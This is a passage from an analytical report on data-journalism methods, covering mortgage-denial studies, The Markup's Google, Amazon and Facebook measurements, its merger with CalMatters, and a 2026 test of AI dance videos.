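Economists in the Federal Reserve system had access to the missing fields. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) published their analysis, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, in the Journal of Finance. An earlier working paper (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the design in detail. It covers nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019, all of which lenders had run through one of three government-related underwriting systems.

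Lenders denied 18 percent of the Black applicants and 8 percent of the White ones, a gap of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. The economists first controlled for the underwriting system's recommendation, which cut the gap to 4.3 points. They then also controlled for credit score, the two ratios, income, loan amount, county and individual lender. The remaining gaps, which they call "excess denials", were 2.0 points for Black applicants, 0.9 for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 for Asian applicants.

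The economists next asked whether lenders were reacting to risks missing from the confidential file, such as how much cash an applicant has in reserve. Underwriting systems take some of these risks into account but are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. With the same financial controls, the systems were 1.5 percentage points more likely to withhold a recommendation from Black applicants than from White ones. The economists infer that the Black applicants were somewhat riskier in ways the file does not record. The difference was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this explanation accounts for much less of their excess denials.

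For their other evidence, the economists compared the 100 largest lenders, measuring each one's strictness by how often it denied White applicants with a given financial profile. Stricter lenders had larger racial gaps. Excess denials of Black applicants were 3.8 percentage points in the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 in the most lenient third. In a smaller sample, borrowers from stricter lenders fell behind on their payments less often, even when their scores and ratios were similar. The economists conclude that strict lenders apply tougher standards on unrecorded risks, and that minority applicants fail to meet these standards more often.

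That probably explains part of the gap. But a strict lender also turns away more borderline applicants, which gives its staff more chances to treat people unequally. The correlation alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so the economists tried some indirect tests. Gaps were no smaller at online lenders, where applicants do not meet anyone in person, and the other tests gave no clear sign of discrimination either.

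The study tests whether lenders treat applicants differently when their recorded finances are the same. It does not test whether lending rules are fair, whether credit reports contain more errors for some groups, or whether earlier discrimination lowered people's scores. It also found that Black borrowers were more likely to have closings delayed and far more likely to have to redo paperwork because of delays. Lenders often attribute excess denials to incomplete applications or unverified information, so worse service could explain some of those denials.

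The study also differs from The Markup's model in that it includes refinancing and government-insured loans, covers an extra year and measures gaps in percentage points instead of odds.

### Closer comparisons

Two other studies used the confidential data to examine conventional home-purchase loans, the kind The Markup examined. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (2022) is by Ky and Lim, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?* (2022) is by Popick, an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator. The table gives each study's gap with White applicants in percentage points, before and after controls.

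| Study | Loans | Black | Hispanic or Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bhutta and colleagues | Purchase and refinancing, 2018–2019 | 9.1 → 2.0 | 2.9 → 0.9 | 1.2 → 1.4 |
| Ky and Lim | Conventional purchase, 2018–2020 | 4.5 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 1.5 | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| Popick | Conventional purchase, 2020 | 7.8 → 1.9 | 4.2 → 1.3 | not studied |

Ky and Lim come closest to testing the industry's objection, because they added credit scores last. With income, loan amount and the two ratios already in the model, the gap for Black applicants was 3.9 points. Adding credit scores reduced it by about a quarter, to 2.9. The reduction would probably be larger among all applicants, since the study excluded anyone with a score below 620.

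They also ran a logistic regression, which produced odds ratios of 1.82 for Black applicants, 1.85 for Asian applicants and 1.45 for Latino applicants. The Black and Latino ratios almost match The Markup's, although this model includes credit scores. The match is partly a coincidence, because the samples differ and including the scores did shrink the gap. But the results show that an odds ratio of 1.8 and a gap of two or three percentage points can describe the same situation. Lenders denied only 3.0 percent of the White applicants in this sample, so a gap of a few points is proportionally large.

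Credit scores cannot explain the results for Asian applicants. Their average score in the Bhutta study was 12 points higher than White applicants', and adding controls slightly widened their gap in both studies that measured it. Ky and Lim suggest that immigrants may have more trouble documenting their income or credit history, but could not test this.

The objection that The Markup exaggerated the problem by leaving out FHA loans also looks weak. Popick found that the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 4.4 points on FHA purchase loans, more than twice the 1.9 points on conventional ones. Bhutta and colleagues found roughly similar gaps across loan types.

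The researchers disagree more about emphasis than about numbers. When Ky and Lim controlled for the underwriting system's recommendation, the gap they found for Black applicants fell to 2.0 points, the same as in the Bhutta study. Bhutta and colleagues stress that this is much smaller than the roughly 8 points a well-known study found in Boston in the early 1990s. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, who also had lenders' confidential data, call the remaining disparities "economically meaningful" in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024). Popick warns against reading the gaps he found as evidence of illegal discrimination, because lenders use information that the file lacks.

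The Housing Center at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, goes further in its criticism. It argues in *Exploring alternative explanations for appraisal under valuation* that data on purchase loans show no evidence of systemic discrimination after accounting for risk. Bhutta and colleagues cite the centre's reply to The Markup as an example of using later defaults to test for bias. They consider that method unreliable, partly because a group's average default rate is weak evidence about the borderline applicants whom a biased lender would turn away.

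The confidential data support both the finding that the two ratios do not explain the gaps and the industry's claim that credit scores explain part of what The Markup measured. The evidence for deliberate discrimination by lenders remains weak.

### The headline and the coverage

The headline, "The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms", made a claim that the analysis could not test, because The Markup had data on lenders' final decisions but not on the software's recommendations. Angwin acknowledged this in her newsletter, under a subject line that again referred to racial bias in the algorithms. The Bhutta study later showed that the systems do recommend fewer Black applicants, but attributed this to differences in risk.

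The Associated Press distributed the story, and more than 250 outlets published it within three days. At least one newspaper ran it under a more accurate title, *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval decisions*. The Markup told readers that credit scores were missing, but it also said that the applicants of colour looked almost the same on paper as the White ones except for their race, which nobody could know without the scores. The story opens with a couple in Charlotte who had high credit scores, which may have led readers to assume that the scores were not the problem.

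Other outlets' accounts varied. Marketplace (2021) said the reporters could not control for credit scores, and Inman mentioned both missing fields. The Real Deal's *Secret bias in mortgage algorithms hurts borrowers of color* (2021) said lenders had denied people because of bias in the algorithms. Homeownership Matters' *A secret bias against Blacks exists in mortgage approval algorithms* called that bias "inherent". FinRegLab's summary of the article said the gaps appeared despite comparable credit scores, which presents the main limitation as a finding. These examples are too few to show how common such errors were, but the mistakes about algorithms follow The Markup's own headline.

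Angwin suggested that the CFPB add the underwriting systems' decisions to its public data, along with credit scores grouped into broad bands to protect privacy. García and Garriga reported in 2026 that the public file still contained no credit scores.

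## Data collected by the newsroom's own engineers, from Google search to AI video

The insurance and mortgage investigations used records that companies had filed with a government. The Markup had no such records of what Google, Amazon and Facebook showed their users, so its own staff had to collect the data.

### Programmers on the reporting staff

The Markup launched in 2020 with a newsroom of 19 that paired reporters with data journalists and engineers. A year later half the staff were programmers, Angwin said in *Julia Angwin on The Markup’s Groundbreaking Data Journalism*, an interview on the podcast Reimagining the Internet. In the larger newsrooms where she had worked, perhaps ten data reporters served hundreds of colleagues, who had to wait for help. At The Markup the data reporters had no separate editor and proposed investigations themselves. They also cost more than other reporters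 because other employers wanted them too.

Surya Mattu, the senior data engineer, had graduated from the University of Nottingham and New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, according to ProPublica's *Surya Mattu*. He had been an engineer at Bell Labs and contributed to ProPublica's investigation of criminal sentencing software. At The Markup he built Blacklight, a tool that checks any website for trackers, and led the study of Facebook feeds.

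Leon Yin, who did The Markup's data work on Google and Amazon, had never worked in a newsroom before. He had a computer science degree from New York University, Talking Biz News reported, and had been a software engineer at NASA and a researcher at the university's Center for Social Media and Politics.

### Measuring Google's results page

In July 2020, Yin and the reporter Adrianne Jeffries published a measurement of how much of the search results page Google gives to itself. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Google's Search Results* explains the method.

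The reporters first needed a sample of searches, which Google does not release. The newest public set was 14 years old and came from AOL, and outsiders had been able to identify users in it. The reporters instead used Google Trends, which lists popular searches. Every six hours from 5 November 2019 to 7 January 2020, their program collected the trending searches on every topic. Google Trends breaks these into root terms such as "allergy" or "skin rash", and the program searched Google for those terms, about 300 a day. It used a browser in New York that imitated an iPhone X and was not logged in to a Google account.

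This produced 42,104 saved pages. After removing duplicates and 1,539 damaged pages, the reporters had 15,269. (The methodology puts the damaged pages at about one percent of the searches without duplicates, but by its own totals they were about 9 percent.)

Yin borrowed the next step from biology, where researchers stain a cell to tell its parts apart. He wrote 68 small programs, called parsers, that recognised each kind of result from markers in the page's code, such as the address a link leads to. A browser then displayed the page again and returned the position, width and height of every result. With these measurements the reporters could colour each result by category and add up the areas:

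Google's share = area of Google's results ÷ area of all results

The calculation leaves out the search bar and the white space between results, which together fill 28.7 percent of the page.

The reporters counted a result as Google's if it led to a Google service, such as YouTube, Maps or another Google search. They also counted "answers" as Google's, meaning the text in boxes that Google fills with facts or with passages copied from other websites. If a box contained a link to an outside website, they counted the link as non-Google and the text around it as Google. They put ads in one separate category and AMP pages in another. Publishers write AMP pages in a format Google created, and Google delivers them from its own servers.

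| Category | First screen | Whole first page |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google | 62.6% | 41.0% |
| Non-Google | 19.2% | 44.8% |
| AMP | 12.1% | 13.3% |
| Ads | 6.1% | 1.0% |

Outside websites therefore took up slightly more of the whole page than Google did, but Google took up most of the top. The reporters approximated the "first screen" as the top 15 percent of each page. On a page of average length, that is 750 pixels, close to the iPhone's 812. But the pages were 1,400 to 9,100 pixels long, so the "first screen" ranged from 210 to 1,365.

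Yin and Jeffries checked 741 stained pages by eye and found errors in 74, mostly in the measurements. Correcting the errors changed no category's share of the whole page by more than a tenth of a percent. They did not check how the corrections affected each category's share of the first screen.

### What counts as Google's

Google's spokeswoman, Lara Levin, called the study "flawed and misleading" and objected that trending searches are not representative and produce more fact boxes than a random sample would. That is probably true. Such boxes appeared in three out of four searches, and searching for a bare term like "allergy" may have produced more of them than the longer phrases people type. The 41 percent figure applies only to the searches in the study. The newsroom responded in November 2020 with Simple Search, a browser extension that shows results without the boxes. Angwin explained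 in The Markup's *De-cluttering Your Search Results* (2020) that readers could use it to see how much space Google took up in their own searches. The extension does not produce a better average, however.

Levin also said AMP pages were links to outside publishers. Counting them that way would raise the non-Google share of the page to 58.1 percent, but it would not change the 41 percent figure, which did not include AMP pages.

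Her more important objection was to counting answers as Google's. She said many websites want Google to quote them in a box because it brings them visitors, but she declined to provide figures. The Markup tested a rule more favorable to Google, counting a whole box as non-Google if it contained any outside link. Google's share fell to 48.7 percent of the first screen, but only by about 3 points, to 38 percent, of the whole page. If AMP pages also count as non-Google, the first screen is roughly 49 percent Google and 45 percent everyone else.

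Even this rule counts answers without an outside link as Google's. The methodology separates answers from Google's other results for two topics, business and entertainment. If no answers were counted as Google's, its share of the whole page would fall from 38.7 to 25.5 percent for business searches and from 42.7 to 31 percent for entertainment. If those topics are typical, between a quarter and a third of the 41 percent comes from counting answers as Google's.

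The Markup wrote that Google gave itself the most space on the first screen under every definition it tried. It did not try a definition that excluded all answers, which would put outside websites ahead of Google for business searches, 32.6 percent to 27.8 percent. The reporters' definition works well for judging whether Google keeps people on its own pages, since someone who reads an answer there may never click, but less well for judging whether Google promotes its other businesses.

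### Amazon's brands

For The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021), Yin and Jeffries ran 11,342 popular searches on 21 January 2021. They kept the 3,492 whose first page included an Amazon-brand product or one whose maker sold it only on Amazon. These products were 5.8 percent of everything on the pages but had the top spot in 19.5 percent of the searches. Competing brands made up 76.9 percent of the products and had the top spot in 20.8 percent of the searches. Amazon had sold the remaining top spots to advertisers.

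The 19.5 percent applies only to searches where Amazon had something of its own to show. Across all 11,342 searches, the figure would be about 6 percent.

To test whether Amazon's products had earned their position by being better or more popular, Yin compared the first and second unsponsored products on the same page, 1,415 pairs in all, and trained a random forest to predict which one Amazon had put first. A random forest trains many decision trees, the technique used in the Allstate analysis, each on a random part of the data, and uses their most common prediction. The inputs included star ratings, the number of reviews, whether Amazon sold or shipped the product, whether it was among the three most-clicked products for a popular search, and whether it was an Amazon brand or exclusive. Yin added a random number as a control.

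The random forest was right 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 63.5 percent without the information about Amazon's brands and was 70.7 percent with that information alone. Removing the number of reviews lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Removing any of the other real factors lowered it by between 0.8 and 1.3 points, which means little, because removing the random number lowered it by 0.9 points.

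So the brand predicts the top spot better than ratings or reviews do, but that does not prove that Amazon's software ranks products higher because of their brand. Yin had no data on sales or returns and only limited data on clicks, and he left out price because package sizes varied. If Amazon's brands were cheap and sold well, software that ranked products by sales would put them first regardless of who owned them.

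The labels on the page are better evidence of what Amazon intended. Amazon put the words "featured from our brands" on 83.9 percent of its products in the top spot, and no competing brand could have won a place with that label. Amazon's spokeswoman, Nell Rona, said these were "merchandising placements" and not search results, although the page's code put them in the search results grid. By an independent calculation, Amazon products without the label held the top spot in only about 3 percent of the searches, less than their share of the products. This calculation is rough, because other Amazon products might move up if the labelled ones disappeared. The study clearly shows that Amazon reserved space for its own products, but it is much weaker evidence that Amazon also favoured them in the ordinary ranking.

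### A paid panel of Facebook users

Every Facebook user sees a different page, so Mattu's team built a desktop application called Citizen Browser and paid more than 1,000 people to install it and sign in to Facebook through it. One to three times a day, the application recorded what Facebook showed on the homepage and which groups and pages it recommended. Angwin said on Reimagining the Internet that eight developers had taken ten months to build the application and that it cost half a million dollars a year to run.

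In October 2020 The Markup (2020) announced a "nationally representative panel". In her farewell in The Markup (2023), Angwin called the result "a representative sample to test some hypotheses". The project's methodology, The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021), doesn't support that description. About 95 percent of the people approached never completed registration. Many did not trust the software, and nobody could join using only a phone. These are some of the differences between the panel in December 2020 and the country:

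| | Panel | United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 5.6% | 16.4% |
| Four-year degree or higher | 45.0% | 31.0% |
| Voted for Biden, among voters | 65.6% | 51.3% |
| Voted for Trump, among voters | 30.7% | 46.9% |

(The methodology includes non-voters in the panel's percentages, and the table removes them so that the two columns match.)

Angwin argued in 2023 that a small sample can describe a very large population. That is true of a random sample, but the people who refused to join this panel probably differed from those who agreed. She was more careful in the 2021 interview, where she called the panel "skewed".

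The skew matters for only some hypotheses. The reporters could use almost any panel to show that Facebook still recommended political groups after promising to stop, because finding such recommendations was enough. Comparing what Biden and Trump voters saw takes a reasonable number of each, and even then the Trump voters who agreed to install a newsroom's software may not be typical. The reporters could not use the panel to reliably estimate how many Americans saw a particular story.

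The reporters also couldn't tell why the feeds differed. To protect privacy, the software deleted the names of panellists and their friends, so the reporters couldn't separate Facebook's choices from the effect of having, say, mostly conservative friends. Angwin said they had decided that privacy was more important than answering that question.

### Rerunning the analysis and repeating the study

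Anyone who doubts the Allstate analysis can download the table the reporters used. Repeating the Google searches, however, produces new pages, so a different result would not show that the first was wrong. The reporters also discarded 1,539 saved pages whose images or code had expired before they could be processed in March 2020.

Companies also change their behaviour. Waldfogel (2024), an economist at the University of Minnesota, analysed more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites and found that the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands shrank by more than ten positions in October 2023, as regulators were paying closer attention. Other major brands stayed where they were. A repeat of the 2021 study would now measure a different system. Facebook also changed its code in a way that temporarily made it hard for Citizen Browser to collect data, according to Digiday's *The Markup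 and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users*.

For Google, The Markup published all its parsers, so critics can change the definition of an answer and see what the code does. For Amazon, it published a list of 137,428 Amazon brand and exclusive products, the code for the product comparisons, and the random forest's accuracy with every combination of inputs. According to The Markup's *Save the Date* (2021), it put its Facebook data and analyses on GitHub only after removing personal details. The system deleted the original captures after a month, and no staff member ever saw them. Outsiders can therefore check calculations on the cleaned data, but not whether the cleaning removed something important.

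### Departures and the move to CalMatters

The people most responsible for this work left The Markup within a year of each other. Mattu left in August 2022 and now leads the Digital Witness Lab at Princeton University. Angwin left in February 2023. Yin left in July 2023 and later joined Bloomberg News.

Angwin started Proof News, another nonprofit, in early 2024 with a staff of six. Nieman Lab's *Proof News is Julia Angwin’s attempt to bring the scientific method* (2024) describes an "ingredients label" on each story that lists the hypothesis, sample size, techniques, findings and limitations. The label is much shorter than a Markup methodology, and a reader can understand it without knowing statistics. Angwin told Nieman Lab that she would not put stories through formal peer review because journalism has to move faster than science.

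CalMatters acquired The Markup in April 2024. The Markup's 28 employees joined CalMatters' 72 and nobody lost a job, according to Axios' *California news nonprofit CalMatters acquires tech news nonprofit The Markup*. The Markup kept its name as a publication, but Nieman Lab's *Seeking “innovative,” “stable,” and “interested”* (2024) reported that the staff would form one newsroom under CalMatters' editor. Neil Chase, CalMatters' chief executive, said he admired The Markup's refusal to track readers, but CalMatters used such data to serve its own readers. He said the two organizations had not yet worked out what to do. The Markup promised in its announcement to keep publishing methodologies.

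The Markup has continued to publish *Show Your Work* methodologies, but less often. In February 2026, the first of three pages in the series index listed the ten newest. The oldest of those was Yin's study of internet prices, published before he left, so the ten cover at least two and a half years, an average of at most four a year. In 2020 the newsroom published at least six, on Allstate, tenant screening, banned goods on Amazon, Google, website trackers and the price of campaign ads on Facebook.

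These numbers are a poor measure of the work involved. The Markup's *How We Investigated the Tenant Screening Industry* (2020) describes reading roughly 150 relevant lawsuits, and the Google study took nearly a year.

### The test of AI-generated dance videos

The Markup and CalMatters published their first methodology of 2026, *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos*, on 21 January. In late 2025, they had tested whether four commercial models could turn a written description into a video of a person performing a particular dance. The models were OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, and two from Chinese companies, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3.

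The reporters wrote nine prompts, each describing one dancer. The dances included the Macarena, the Mashed Potato, two TikTok dances, a folklórico dance from Jalisco in Mexico and the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians in California. The reporters ran each prompt once on each model, which produced 36 videos. Sora 2 rejected three prompts until the reporters changed them, in one case by replacing "politician in a suit" with "man in a suit".

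A reviewer marked each video pass or fail on six points: whether the person danced at all, did the requested dance, kept the same appearance and moved like a human being, and whether the setting and the camera angle matched the prompt. A second reviewer was consulted when necessary. Dancers who knew the cultural dances judged those videos, and the reporters compared the pop dance videos with YouTube clips.

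The person danced in 35 of the 36 videos, but none showed the requested dance. Eleven videos had faults in appearance or movement, such as a head turning separately from its body. Emma Andre, a choreographer, called Veo's attempt at a modern dance exercise "staggeringly lifelike", though it was not the exercise in the prompt. The Markup's news story *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026) also reports that similar tests in late 2024 produced more impossible limbs and more visible errors.

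The result is strong evidence that these four versions could not reliably produce a named dance in late 2025, but it doesn't show which was best or rule out an occasional success. A model that got the dance right one time in five would still have about a 13 percent chance of failing nine times in a row. The reporters had also used ChatGPT to edit the prompts to follow OpenAI's guide for Sora 2, which may have put the other three at a disadvantage. Adding step-by-step instructions for the dances did not make the videos more accurate. *HumanScore*, a larger test of human movement in 13 video models, also found that videos could look plausible even when the bodies in them moved incorrectly.

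The methodology includes the prompts, videos, scores and reference clips, so readers can watch the videos and dispute the scores. Two academics who work in China reviewed a draft. Unlike the Google and Amazon methodologies, this one has no section for the companies' replies.
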